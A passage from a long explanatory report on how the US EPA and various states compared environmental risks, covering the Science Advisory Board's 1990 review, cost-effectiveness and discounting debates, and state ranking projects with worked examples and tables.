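It is harder still to say whether public opinion caused EPA's priorities. Morgenstern claimed only that the two were "closely aligned". Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, so the opinions polled from 1984 to 1986 can't have caused it, although earlier public concern may have.

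Public opinion most likely influenced EPA's priorities through Congress. William Reilly, who followed Thomas as Administrator, wrote in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) that environmental laws reflected constituents' opinions better than they reflected scientific judgment. GAO also thought that Congress often turned public perceptions into mandates for EPA. Once a law passed, EPA had little room to depart from it. One of Reilly's policy officials told Science that only about 5 percent of the agency's budget was truly flexible. With so little flexibility, EPA could hardly have adjusted its budget to each new poll.

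News of disasters may have influenced both the public and Congress. According to a caption beside Reilly's article, this pattern goes back to 1948, when smog from a zinc works in Donora, Pennsylvania, killed more than 20 people and drew national attention to air pollution. Reilly also complained that the press focused on a "pollutant of the week" and rarely asked how it compared with other problems.

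Disasters may also explain why chemical accidents don't fit the pattern. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Roper polls covered this period. In 1986, Congress passed a law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about local chemicals, and EPA had only just begun to carry it out when its staff compared effort with risk soon afterward. The disaster may have raised public concern first, then led Congress to act, and only later increased the agency's effort. One case can't prove this, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that EPA followed the polls directly.

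The kind of regulation a problem needed may have mattered too. Mike Gruber, an EPA staff member, observed in EPA Journal's *Our Environmental Priorities* (1988) that Americans wanted strong control of pollution but disliked federal interference in where they lived, what they built and how they drove. He thought this helped explain why EPA had failed to control noise or reduce pollution through transportation planning. The same dislike could have kept EPA out of people's houses, where many of the neglected risks were. If so, telling people more about these risks wouldn't necessarily have led to much more effort to reduce them.

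### When the smaller risk deserves the next dollar

Even if the ranks were right and EPA did put little effort into several of the largest risks, that might not have been a mistake. Morgenstern called the divergence "not necessarily inappropriate", and according to the newsletter RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, EPA conceded the same in its 1987 report.

One reason is that existing controls may be keeping a risk low, as with lead. Morgenstern thought this was true of water pollution from industry and cities. He didn't think controls explained the low ranks for hazardous and solid waste, because those risks seemed low even though the country hadn't spent much on controlling them.

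That is a fair point about old dumps but a weaker one about active waste sites. EPA's rules for active sites were partly meant to keep waste out of groundwater, and Allen noted that groundwater moves slowly and can stay polluted for a very long time. The number of people ill today is therefore a poor measure of what the rules prevent.

The other reason is that a large risk may be expensive to reduce, so that its marginal risk reduction is small. Imagine that one problem causes 10,000 cases of illness a year and another causes 500. EPA can spend money on either in steps of $10 million a year, and each step prevents the following number of cases:

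| Step | Large risk (10,000 cases) | Small risk (500 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 8 | 20 |
| Second $10 million | 6 | 10 |
| Third $10 million | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth $10 million | 2 | 2 |

If EPA has spent nothing so far, it should spend the first $10 million on the small risk, where the money prevents 20 cases instead of 8. It should spend the second $10 million there too. After that, another $10 million prevents only 5 cases from the small risk but 8 from the large one, so EPA should switch to the large one.

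With $40 million, the best plan is to spend $20 million on each problem, which prevents 20 + 10 + 8 + 6 = 44 cases. Spending it all on the large risk would prevent only 20, and spending it all on the small risk would prevent 37. The total size of each problem matters to this calculation only because it limits how many cases can be prevented.

Morgenstern accepted the principle. Since staff hadn't studied how controllable the risks were, he wrote, they couldn't be certain that more attention to the largest ones would be an improvement. But he strongly suspected that it would, for two reasons:

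1. He expected returns to diminish within each program, because managers would take the most cost-effective actions first.
2. He expected the first steps on any large, neglected risk to be very good value. Even where EPA couldn't regulate, it could start with research, public education and work on new laws.

The same table illustrates his argument. Suppose EPA has already spent $30 million on the small risk and nothing on the large one. Moving $10 million from the small risk to the large one would allow 5 more cases of illness from the small risk and prevent 8 from the large one, for a net reduction of 3 cases. Someone who knew only EPA's past spending and that returns diminish would have some reason to favor the neglected problem.

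This is a good argument for trying inexpensive first steps, but it doesn't show how much money to move. It also holds only if such steps would work on the neglected problem. If the first $10 million spent on the large risk prevented only 1 case, EPA would do better to leave the money where it was. Morgenstern acknowledged that his staff had not done the supporting analysis.

Returns also don't always diminish from the first dollar. In *Not by Risk Alone* (1992), an article on EPA's research budget, Shifrin warned that a program may achieve nothing until its funding reaches a "critical mass." She cited a 1991 request of $11.3 million for pollution prevention research, which officials routinely called a top priority. The request was less than the cost of cleaning up one failed recycling plant on the Superfund list.

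In the example, suppose the first $20 million spent on the large risk pays for research and prevents no illness, and the next $10 million uses the results to prevent 40 cases. An official who compared the options $10 million at a time would never fund the research, because neither of the first two steps prevents any cases. Yet EPA could prevent 60 cases with $40 million by spending $30 million on the large risk and $10 million on the small one. For problems like this, officials have to compare whole programs as well as the next step.

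They also need reasonable estimates of what each program would achieve, and these can be as uncertain as the risks. Outdoor air pollution ranked high with both the public and EPA's staff. But GAO cited an analysis in which the economist Paul Portney put the annual cost of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act at $29 billion to $36 billion and the benefits at $6 billion to $25 billion. By his estimates, the law cost more than it was worth, even though it addressed a high-ranking problem.

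EPA's later study, *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act from 1990 to 2020* (2011), reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated benefits of about $2 trillion and costs of about $65 billion for 2020. Most of the benefits came from preventing early deaths by reducing fine particles in the air. EPA was evaluating its own program, so its estimates warrant some caution, but the gap is far too large for small differences in method to explain. An official who had relied on the earlier estimate could have rejected one of the agency's best investments.

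### Ranking risks or ranking solutions

By the early 1990s, people were debating these questions under the slogan "worst things first". Shifrin found versions of the phrase in several places. Don Ritter, a member of Congress, used one in a 1991 hearing when he proposed that EPA's research budget go to the worst environmental risks first. John Applegate, a law professor, used the phrase as the title of a 1992 article about controlling toxic chemicals and the information regulators need to do so.

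In November 1992, Resources for the Future, a research organization in Washington, held a conference on EPA's approach. Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding edited the papers as *Worst Things First?* (1994). Some contributors defended the approach, and others proposed different starting points, including preventing pollution, treating the most polluted communities fairly, and developing cleaner technology. Mary O'Brien, one of the critics, argued that the country should address its environmental problems instead of ranking them.

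The critics' best argument is that a ranking of problems can hide good solutions. In EPA's cancer tables, for example, the solvent tetrachloroethylene appears in the estimates for worker exposure, indoor air pollution and inactive waste sites. A safer substitute could reduce all three risks and keep the solvent out of future waste sites. But an official who looked at one problem area at a time would see only part of the benefit and might conclude that the substitute wasn't worth the money. If EPA had listed possible actions and added up the benefits of each, the substitute could have ranked much higher.

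Shifrin valued priority-setting and thought comparing risks could contribute to it. But she also worried that if budgets depended only on the size of each risk, officials could lose sight of other things that mattered, such as the different methods for reducing a risk, how evenly risks were distributed, and the cost of changing the agenda. A program that stops and restarts whenever its rank changes may waste a lot of what it spends.

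Supporters of comparing risks had a reasonable reply. Reilly argued that EPA needed a way to tell "the broken bones from bruises" before it could decide what to treat. A complete list of solutions would also be very long, since each of the 31 problems could have dozens. Staff could use a rough ranking of problems to decide where to look first.

Few of the supporters wanted to allocate money by size of risk alone. Terry Davies, who had by then joined EPA as head of its policy office, told Science that he wanted to include the feasibility and cost of each remedy. GAO made the same recommendation in 1991. Both sides therefore agreed that solutions matter, but they still disagreed about whether ranking the problems first would help people find good solutions.

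The answer depends a lot on the categories used. Critics were right to object that a list organized by EPA's existing programs was likely to miss solutions that cut across them. But ranking solutions still requires the difficult science. To compare a new solvent with a radon campaign, EPA would need to estimate how many people each hazard was harming and how much of that harm each action would prevent.

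### The price of a year of life

Tammy Tengs and colleagues came closest to listing solutions for the whole country. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), they collected published economic analyses of 587 measures that could prevent early deaths in the United States, from medical treatments to road safety and pollution rules. They adjusted the results where they could to a common measure, the net cost of saving one year of life, because the original analyses had used different methods.

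Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. These were the medians:

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

The median for toxic substances was almost 150 times the median for medical care. This might suggest that environmental protection was a poor way to save lives, whichever problem EPA put first.

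Tengs and John Graham then asked how many more lives the country could save by spending the same money differently. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), they estimated that the country was spending about $21.4 billion a year on the 185 measures for which they had national data, and that these measures prevented about 56,700 early deaths a year. They then calculated what would happen if the same money went to the most cost-effective measures first, as Morgenstern's textbook agency would spend it. This would prevent about 60,000 more early deaths a year, roughly doubling the total.

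Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, objected to how advocates of regulatory reform used these results. They had blamed the 60,000 deaths on wasteful environmental regulation. In *Five Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), she pointed out that the government had never put most of the study's environmental measures into effect, so it couldn't save money by dropping them. The high median for toxic substances is also a poor guide to actual spending, because it includes proposals that officials may have rejected for being so expensive.

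Heinzerling's earlier article, *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), criticized how analysts discount future lives. Her main target was a widely cited table by John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, who had discounted future deaths at 10 percent a year. Discounting matters most for cancer, because people often fall ill decades after exposure. At 10 percent, preventing a death 30 years from now counts as 1 ÷ 1.10³⁰, or about 0.06 of a death today, which makes a rule look about 17 times as expensive per life saved. Tengs and her colleagues used 5 percent, so a year of life gained 30 years from now counts as 0.23 of a year and looks about four times as expensive.

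Economists have a serious reason for discounting. Money left unspent today can earn interest and may pay for more protection later. If they discounted future costs but not future lives, a program could look better each time the government postponed it. But the choice of rate makes a large difference, and discounting makes programs that prevent slow diseases look worse. Some of the gap between toxic substances and medical care comes from this choice. Discounting at 5 percent over 30 years can't explain most of a 150-fold difference, though, so many of the proposed rules probably were expensive ways to save lives.

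The cost per year of life saved also leaves out much of what EPA was trying to do, such as preventing nonfatal illnesses and protecting ecosystems. A rule that saved a wetland but no human lives would have an infinite cost by this measure, however cheap it was.

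## What did the Science Advisory Board change in 1990?

Soon after William Reilly became EPA's Administrator in early 1989, he asked the Science Advisory Board to review the staff's 1987 ranking. The board agreed that EPA should compare risks, but it rejected the list of 31 problems and declined to rank the health risks. It also told EPA to look for where it could reduce risk the most, which isn't always where the risk is largest.

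### The committee and its task

Reilly asked the board to check the 1987 ranking against newer evidence, suggest strategies for reducing the major risks, and propose better methods for future comparisons. He also asked it to merge the four rankings into two, as far as possible, by combining cancer with other health effects and ecological damage with welfare losses. The request for strategies was unusual because the board normally reviewed scientific and engineering evidence, not policy.

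A special committee of 39 people did the work. Most came from universities, and others from state governments, companies such as General Motors and Union Carbide, and the Environmental Defense Fund. Two subcommittees, one on ecology and welfare and one on human health, reviewed the rankings. A third, on strategic options, looked at ways to reduce risks. After a year of meetings, twelve of them public, the board sent Reilly its report, *Reducing Risk*, in September 1990.

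The committee wasn't entirely independent of the earlier project. Alvin Alm, who chaired the strategic options group, wrote in EPA Journal that as EPA's deputy head he had ordered a staff study of risk-based priorities. The 1987 comparison grew out of that study. Frederick Allen, a member of the 1987 task force, coordinated the committee's staff. The committee's support for comparing risks is therefore weaker evidence than its criticism of how EPA had done it.

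### A good idea with a bad list

The committee praised EPA's staff for looking beyond their own programs. It thought the attempt mattered more than the accuracy of the rankings, and it repeated the finding that EPA's resources correlated poorly with risk.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the committee's doubts about the rankings, since measuring how far spending departs from the order of the risks requires knowing the order. A weaker claim is still reasonable, that spending probably did not match risk closely. EPA had rarely compared its programs, so a close match would have been largely luck.

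The committee's main complaint was that the 31 categories mixed pollutants, such as hazardous air pollutants, with sources of pollution, such as oil spills, and "receptors", meaning whoever receives the exposure, such as workers. A single substance such as benzene could therefore contribute to several categories, which made it hard to compare risks such as worker exposure and air pollution meaningfully.

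The committee proposed starting from specific toxic substances, or definable mixtures of them, and estimating people's total exposure to each. Analysts would put the data in a matrix of sources, exposures, substances and health effects. They could then add up the harm from benzene, or the harm to workers, without treating these as separate problems.

The committee also objected that EPA's list left out habitat loss and the decline in genetic diversity. The objection about habitat was slightly unfair, because the 1987 ecological group had ranked physical damage to aquatic habitats near the top. But the list had no entry for cleared forests or extinct species.

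The ecology and welfare group questioned EPA's welfare ranking because it disagreed with some of the economic assumptions and thought there was too little data. The health group doubted that anyone could yet rank health risks accurately. One of its members, Nancy Kim, wrote in EPA Journal that of roughly 70,000 chemicals in commerce, fewer than 10,000 had any data on health effects, and about 100 had direct data on people. She thought the gaps in exposure data might be even worse.

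The committee also found no easy way to rank cancer and other illnesses together, so Reilly didn't get the single health ranking he had asked for.

### The board's own lists

The committee replaced the numbered rankings with broad groups. The order within each group has no significance.

| | Relatively high risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology and welfare | Habitat alteration and destruction; species extinction and loss of biological diversity; depletion of the ozone layer; global climate change | Herbicides and pesticides; toxic chemicals, nutrients, oxygen-depleting waste and cloudiness in surface water; acid deposition; toxic air pollutants | Oil spills; groundwater pollution; radioactive substances; acid runoff to surface water; waste heat |
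| Human health | Outdoor air pollutants; worker exposure to chemicals in industry and agriculture; indoor pollution, including radon; pollutants in drinking water | No list | No list |

The health group listed only the problems with the firmest evidence of high risk. It thought pesticide residues on food and toxic chemicals in consumer products might also be serious, but had weaker data on them. So a problem's absence from the health list doesn't mean the group considered it a low risk.

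The health group combined all outdoor air pollutants into one category, whereas the 1987 ranking had oddly separated criteria pollutants from airborne carcinogens. But the group still worked from EPA's list of problems, so some overlaps remained. For example, it counted solvents from consumer products as part of indoor pollution, which it rated high, but it did not rate consumer products themselves high.

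Mark Harwell, an ecologist on the committee, described in EPA Journal how his group made the ecological list:

1. Members divided nature into types of ecosystem and environmental problems into types of stress.
2. They estimated how widespread each stress was, how much damage it did to each type of ecosystem, and how long recovery would take.
3. They compared the results across ecosystems to find the stresses that posed the greatest overall risk.

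Harwell argued that this was feasible because setting priorities requires knowing only relative risks. An ecologist can be confident that climate change is a greater threat than waste heat without putting a precise number on either.

The results were close to those of 1987. Ozone depletion and global warming again ranked at the top, and oil spills and groundwater pollution near the bottom. This agreement is only modest evidence that the order was right, because the methods were related. A panel convened at Cornell University had given the 1987 group a similar scheme of ecosystems and stresses, and Harwell worked at Cornell when he served on the board's committee.

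### Lasting damage and the insurance argument

The committee wanted any comparison to give considerable weight to how far a problem extends and how long it lasts. These are often easier to judge than the exact harm, so they can guide a ranking when better data is missing.

For example, suppose an oil spill halves the life in 1,000 square kilometers of coastal water for four years, after which the water fully recovers. The loss is 1,000 × 0.5 × 4 = 2,000 square-kilometer-years. Suppose also that a developer permanently destroys 50 square kilometers of marsh. Over the first century alone, that loss is 50 × 1 × 100 = 5,000 square-kilometer-years. The marsh loss is 2.5 times as large, even though the marsh covers a twentieth of the area and its destruction would get less news coverage.

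The committee rated oil spills low by similar reasoning, though it didn't publish a formula like this. It thought nature usually recovers from spills, whereas the destruction of wetlands and the loss of species may be irreversible. Meanwhile, the share of people who told Roper that oil spills were "very serious" rose from 38 percent in 1988 to 60 percent after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989.

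The committee also argued that some risks are so serious, and recovery from them so slow, that society should act before the evidence is complete. It compared the cost of acting early to "a kind of insurance premium". Waiting could be more dangerous than taking action that later proved inefficient or unnecessary.

Suppose a problem has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and spending $1 billion now would halve that damage. On average, the spending prevents 0.05 × $50 billion = $2.5 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile even though it will probably prove unnecessary. If the chance is only 1 percent, the average benefit falls to $0.5 billion, and the spending looks too expensive unless people will pay extra to avoid a disaster, as they do when they insure their houses.

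So the argument depends on at least a rough probability, which may be missing. The committee set no limit on the size of the premium, but it suggested making the decision easier by choosing measures that have other benefits. Saving energy, for example, would also clean the air and reduce oil imports. If the $1 billion measure brought $0.6 billion of such benefits, its net cost would be $0.4 billion, and it would be worthwhile even at a 1 percent chance.

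Reilly (1990) took a similar view of climate change when he presented the report. In *Aiming Before We Shoot*, he defended steps that "make sense in their own right", such as a new clean air law and planting trees. He was more skeptical of other countries' promises to cut carbon dioxide, because he thought large cuts would require energy taxes or more nuclear power.

The committee didn't treat uncertainty entirely consistently. It was willing to rate a widespread, long-lasting ecological problem high on incomplete data, but it left pesticide residues off its list of high health risks because the data was weaker. It could argue that extinction is permanent and that changes to the climate may be too. But cancers and birth defects are also often irreversible for the people who have them, and the committee didn't explain why it required firmer evidence for those.

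### Discounting a wetland

The committee also objected to how economists discount future ecological losses. It thought a method that assumes a natural resource will be worth less in the future would encourage people to use up resources they can't replace.

Suppose a wetland provides $1 million a year in flood control and other services, indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5 percent, all those services are worth $1 million ÷ 0.05 = $20 million today. An economist would therefore approve a project that destroys the wetland for a one-time gain of $25 million. Services a century from now hardly affect the decision, because each dollar of them is worth less than one cent today.

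Without discounting, the wetland's endless services would have infinite value, and no gain could justify draining it. It may be better to keep the discount rate but assume that the services become more valuable as wetlands get scarcer. If their value rises by 3 percent a year, the wetland is worth $1 million ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = $50 million, and the project fails the test.

The committee called the standard practice "inappropriate" in its findings, but in its recommendations it wrote only that some of the assumptions behind discounting fail over long periods, and asked EPA to commission a study. The nine members of the ecology and welfare group, which had questioned EPA's economics, all appear from their job titles to have been natural scientists or engineers. Paul Portney, the economist, was in the strategic options group.

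The committee had a stronger case against relying on what people say they would pay to protect nature. Few people would pay much for plankton or fungi, although valuable ecosystems depend on them.

### The largest risk or the best opportunity?

The first five of the board's ten recommendations dealt with priorities. The first, and most important, was that EPA should direct its efforts to the best opportunities for reducing risk. Officials would compare the risks, look for cost-effective ways to reduce them, and choose the most cost-effective. The 1987 staff had set aside the question of cost-effectiveness, but it matters because the next dollar may do more good on a smaller risk.

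The strategic options group tried this on 13 problems, nine of which had ranked high in 1987. It came up with 60 possible actions, from tradable pollution permits to tighter pesticide rules. It also proposed criteria for choosing among them, including the size and likelihood of the risk reduction, the cost, the speed, and whether the action would just move pollution elsewhere.

But the board didn't apply this principle consistently. It told EPA to shift its budget toward the problems "posing the greatest risks", then added that spending needn't be proportional to risk, because some risks are cheap to reduce. A budget officer could read this advice as an instruction to put the largest risks first. Alm was clearer in EPA Journal, where he wrote that managers must ultimately rank the potential to reduce risk.

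The second recommendation was to give ecological risk as much importance as risk to human health. The board thought that EPA had neglected ecosystems and that people's health and prosperity depended on them in the long run. It denied setting a relative value on human and animal life. It also left the health and ecological lists separate, so an official still couldn't use them to choose between cleaning indoor air and protecting a forest.

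The other three recommendations were about putting priorities into practice. The board wanted better data, including a formal system for anticipating new risks, and a major review of the rankings every several years. It wanted EPA's leaders to tell program offices at the start of each budget cycle which high-risk problems seemed underfunded, and to check again before the budget went to the White House. The board thought small, steady changes would be enough. It also wanted EPA to compare risks that no law required it to address.

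### Reilly's speech and the first responses

Reilly released the report at the National Press Club on September 26, 1990. He compared environmental policy to the video game *Space Invaders*, in which players shoot at every enemy ship that appears and never run out of ammunition, but EPA had limited resources. Reilly expected existing pollution programs to cost about $155 billion a year by 2000. Most of the increase would go to cleaning up land, especially hazardous waste sites, federal facilities and leaking tanks, none of which was on the board's lists of high risks.

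He assured his audience that neither he nor the board wanted to abandon work on hazardous waste, and he called for a national debate, including congressional hearings. He also proposed cutting releases of about 15 toxic chemicals by a third by the end of fiscal year 1992 and by more than half by 1995.

The proposal was an odd first response to the report. The board had complained that concern about toxic chemicals and human health dominated EPA's agenda in the 1980s, and this was another program of that kind. It also measured success by the total weight released, about a billion pounds a year, although one chemical can be far more dangerous per pound than another.

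In its March/April 1991 issue, EPA Journal published short responses from 25 people, five of whom had served on the committee. Most supported some use of risk comparisons, but a few supporters read more into the report than it contained. Steve Symms, a Republican senator, summarized the advice as "highest risk first", which left out the board's point about opportunities. Representative Don Ritter claimed the board had demonstrated that solid waste posed a relatively low risk to human health, although the health group had published no list of low risks.

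Lawrie Mott, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, rejected the whole approach. She feared that EPA would address the top few problems and neglect the rest, and thought it should ask for more money instead of choosing among them. GAO's Peter Guerrero noted that the federal deficit was close to $300 billion, which was a reason to doubt that EPA would get more money. Even with a larger budget, EPA would have to put some problems before others. But Mott's worry about the lower-ranked problems was reasonable, especially when nobody was sure of the ranking.

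Bernard Goldstein, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on risk assessment methods, objected that analysts can measure the risk from existing pollution, but the best programs stop hazards from appearing. He gave the example of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a chemical causes mutations. A company that gets a positive result can drop the chemical before anyone is exposed, so the harm it would have done never appears in a ranking. The board had partly anticipated this objection by making pollution prevention its preferred way to reduce risk.

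Adam Finkel, of Resources for the Future, thought EPA could make good use of risk comparisons if it reported their uncertainty. The biochemist Bruce Ames had calculated that a natural toxin in a daily portion of peanut butter was 18 times as risky as the residue of Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, in a daily portion of apple juice. When Finkel allowed for the main uncertainties, he could say with 90 percent confidence only that the peanut butter was between 300 times more risky and 30 times less risky than the juice. He estimated a one-in-three chance that the juice was riskier. Before EPA moved money from Superfund to radon, he wanted officials to examine the uncertainty in the same way and consider what would happen if they had ranked the two risks in the wrong order.

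## What happened when regions, states and cities made their own rankings?

EPA began helping its regional offices and the states make their own rankings in 1987, the year it published its own staff's ranking. According to Richard Minard's *A Focus on Risk* (1991), the agency had at least two reasons. The largest risks in Vermont weren't necessarily the largest in Louisiana. EPA also knew that it could change federal priorities dramatically only if the public and Congress went along, and state projects could reach more people than a staff study.

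Most of the projects produced a ranking, and their health rankings agreed fairly well on the largest risks. A few led to new programs. But there is hardly any evidence that a state or city moved money from a smaller risk to a larger one.

### How the projects spread

EPA had already tried comparing risks locally in the early and mid-1980s, in five places including Philadelphia, Denver and the Kanawha Valley in West Virginia. Staff looked only at cancer, and collecting new pollution data pushed the cost of each project above $1 million. The local advisory committees usually disbanded when the projects ended. According to Debra Gutenson's *Comparative Risk* (1997), EPA learned that the data was often too weak for decisions about particular pollutants but always good enough to compare problems. Later projects therefore used existing data, as the 1987 staff had.

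Three of EPA's ten regional offices were the first to make their own rankings. After seeing their results, EPA's deputy administrator asked the other seven to do the same, and they finished in 1990. These regional projects were small versions of the 1987 study. EPA employees ranked the problems the agency dealt with and involved the public little or not at all.

Washington and Colorado were among the first states to run their own projects. Accounts differ on whether the third pilot was Pennsylvania or Vermont, though Vermont's project started later than the other two. By late 1991, about 13 more states were due to receive EPA grants, and the agency wanted at least 25 to have taken part by the end of 1992. It seems to have missed that target by years, since Gutenson's list in April 1997 had 25 states with projects finished or under way.

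The total depends on what counts as a project. Gutenson's list had 42 finished or under way, including those of cities, counties, tribes and Guam. David Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* (2001) gave a total of 142 completed projects, but 82 of these were for individual counties in Mississippi and 11 were EPA's own national and regional studies. States, territories and other local groups completed the remaining 49.

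EPA funded applicants who committed to involving the main government and outside groups, encouraging extensive public participation, analyzing and ranking risks to health, ecosystems and quality of life, and developing strategies to manage those risks. It also offered training and, from 1993, a guidebook. The participants chose their own methods and made the decisions.

### The usual design

A typical state project differed from the 1987 study mainly in who took part and what they were supposed to do after ranking the risks.

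| | EPA's 1987 study | Typical state project |
|---|---|---|
| Who analyzed the problems | About 75 EPA managers and experts | Technical committees of state employees, often with outside experts |
| Who ranked them | The same people | The technical committees, a public advisory committee, or both |
| Kinds of harm | Cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, welfare losses | Health, ecosystems, quality of life |
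| Single combined ranking | No | Sometimes |
| Action plan | No | Intended as a second phase |

Like the 1987 staff, nearly all the projects ranked residual risk. They usually compared about two dozen problems.

The public's role was often smaller than the table suggests. Technical committees usually ranked the health risks, and the public committee more often worked on the overall ranking. Vermont and Minnesota were exceptions.

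States also adapted the structure to their own needs. In Michigan, a consulting firm coordinated committees of scientists, citizens and officials, and the scientists wrote their papers with few public meetings. Ohio's advisory committee published a draft ranking, then reconsidered some of its criteria and changed the ranking after hearing from the public.

### Vermont's citizens do the ranking

Jonathan Lash, who headed Vermont's Agency of Natural Resources, started the state's project because he thought it would help set a better environmental agenda. Agency staff tended to focus on their own pollutant or set of EPA rules and often missed how their work affected other problems. Lash hired Minard to run the project, which lasted from September 1989 to September 1991.

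State employees formed three work groups, for health, ecosystems and quality of life. But Lash gave the most important decisions to a 20-member public committee, which included elected officials, business and environmental groups, scientists and other residents. This committee settled the list of problems, approved the methods and made the final rankings. A steering committee of department heads had formal authority over the project but never met.

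The public committee held 11 forums and received more than 400 responses to a survey. It asked Vermonters which problems worried them and why. It used the answers to choose seven criteria for quality of life: aesthetics, recreation, economic well-being, fairness, future generations, sense of community, and peace of mind. EPA's staff had deliberately set fairness aside in 1987, but in Vermont a problem could rank higher because it burdened people unfairly. The work groups found, for example, that landfills did most of their damage to aesthetics, fairness and peace of mind, and less to health or ecosystems.

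Economists also tried to estimate what each problem cost the state, but they were rarely willing to total their figures because they could put a price on so little of the damage. Washington and Colorado had the same trouble and discarded or played down most of the economic analyses they had commissioned. In *Comparative Risk and the States* (1996), Minard wrote that officials there also feared the dollar figures would drive every later decision.

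The committee members attended three training sessions and spent a weekend hearing the work groups' findings. They then held more forums before making four rankings, including a combined one. This was their health ranking:

1. Indoor air pollution
2. Toxic substances in the home; toxic substances in the workplace
3. Depletion of the ozone layer
4. Outdoor air pollution
5. Drinking water at the tap
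6. Food safety
7. Pollution of lakes, ponds, rivers and streams
8. Hazardous and radioactive waste
9. Solid waste
10. Pests and pest management

In the survey, the public had worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon. The committee considered indoor air pollution and radon among the state's most serious problems overall and put drinking water somewhere in the middle. Minard judged that the state's budget matched the survey much better than it matched the committee's ranking, so Vermont seemed to have the same gap that Morgenstern had described at EPA.

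The project published its results as *Environment 1991: Risks to Vermont and Vermonters*, but by then Vermont had a new governor. His administration folded the second phase into an internal review of the agency's programs, which aimed to save money during a severe budget squeeze. Minard wrote later that year that the immediate effect of the risk analysis seemed "positive but still small". The clearest result Gutenson reported was a new indoor air program at the state health department. The program addressed the committee's top health risk, and most other projects had no comparable result.

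### Washington's clean air law

Washington's project, Environment 2010, became the standard example of a successful project. It covered future risks as well as current ones and ranked air pollution high. The organizers then held a large "environmental summit" to build political support for reducing the main risks. In 1991, the state passed a comprehensive clean air law.

Minard and Gutenson both credited the project with this law. The law's timing and subject are consistent with that, and the summit gave participants a way to influence legislators. But Congress had amended the federal Clean Air Act in 1990, which gave every state new duties and a reason to revise its own air laws, so Washington State might have passed an air law without the project. The ranking and summit may still have made the law stronger or easier to pass.

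The evidence on spending is less encouraging. Ken Jones reviewed the state and local projects in *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?* (1997) and named Washington and Seattle as rare cases in which agency leaders had used their political influence to change priorities after a ranking. Even there, he wrote, the leaders did not shift resources from a low-risk problem to a high-risk one.

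Minard described a more modest use of the results. When Washington's Department of Ecology had to cut its budget, managers used what they had learned to choose the cuts that would do the least harm, instead of cutting every program by the same percentage, as was usual. This could be a benefit of comparing risks, and it fits with what Jones found. An agency that chooses its cuts carefully can lose less protection without giving any program more money.

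### Two projects with little to show for their rankings

Some participants in California's project doubted from the start that comparing risks was a good idea. To accommodate them, the organizers set up separate groups on environmental justice, economics and education as alternatives to risk ranking. Environmental justice is the concern that pollution falls most heavily on poor and minority communities, a pattern that a statewide total can hide.

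The project's statewide community committee accepted a compromise. In the 1994 final report, the committee said risk rankings were valuable for setting priorities, but only alongside other factors, including costs, public input, the chance to prevent pollution, and the "disparate impacts" of problems on different groups.

California's project didn't lead to an agreed set of priorities. Jones considered its technical analysis one of the most extensive of any project. But three years after the report, the community committee that was supposed to weigh the analysis against other concerns still had not had a chance to review it fully, and there had been no overall ranking or follow-up. Konisky later included a health ranking from California in his study, so the technical experts had apparently ranked at least the health risks.

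In Maine, by contrast, representatives of industry, environmental groups, community groups and government worked together for three years and controlled every step. One subcommittee spent six months designing the ranking process for a two-day retreat, and the participants overhauled it within three hours of starting. They still agreed on a ranking, which they published in January 1996.

The main result Jones reported was that members of the steering committee helped design an alternative to a referendum that would have banned clear-cutting in Maine's forests. This had little to do with the order of the risks. The governor had asked for a collaborative process, and Jones thought it went better because the members had already worked together. If he was right, the project was useful, but a different joint project might have taught them to cooperate just as well.

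### How far did the rankings agree?

Konisky, then at Resources for the Future, compared 39 health rankings from 36 projects, three of which had ranked cancer and other health effects separately. Twelve of the rankings came from EPA's 1987 study and its ten regional projects.

No two projects had used the same list of problems, so he first had to make the rankings comparable. Konisky (1999), in *Comparative Risk Projects*, explained how:

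1. He combined related problems into broad categories, such as indoor air pollution.
2. He converted every ranking to high, medium and low. For a numbered list, he divided the problems into thirds. For a ranking with more than three categories, he counted everything between the top and the bottom as medium.
3. When a project had ranked several parts of a broad category separately, he either used the highest rating or averaged them, and he reported both results.

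Arizona, for example, had rated radon and tobacco smoke high and asbestos low. Under the first rule, indoor air pollution was a high risk. For the second rule, Konisky averaged the ratings, counting high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. The result was (3 + 3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2.3, which rounds to medium.

These are some of his results by the "highest" rule:

| Problem category | Rankings that included it (of 39) | Rankings that rated it high |
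|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | 36 | 29 |
| Outdoor air pollution | 37 | 20 |
| Lead | 17 | 9 |
| Pesticides | 23 | 8 |
| Food quality | 18 | 7 |
| Depletion of the ozone layer | 18 | 7 |
| Drinking water pollution | 30 | 6 |
| Accidental releases | 23 | 4 |
| Hazardous waste | 32 | 3 |
| Surface water pollution | 35 | 3 |

The agreement on indoor air is strong. Under the "average" rule, 27 rankings still rated it high, while the number that rated outdoor air high fell from 20 to 13. EPA's own rankings can't explain the agreement either, because even if all 12 rated indoor air high, at least 17 of the other 27 rankings did too.

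Expert groups and a public committee both ranked indoor air pollution high. EPA's Pacific Northwest office and the state of Arizona left their health rankings to experts, who in both cases rated radon and at least one other indoor pollutant high. Vermont's public committee ranked indoor air first. All three groups ranked hazardous waste fairly near the bottom. They differed more on pesticides, which the Pacific Northwest office rated high. Arizona rated farmworkers' exposure to pesticides low, and Vermont ranked pests and pest management last. These categories cover different things, so part of the disagreement may be about definitions.

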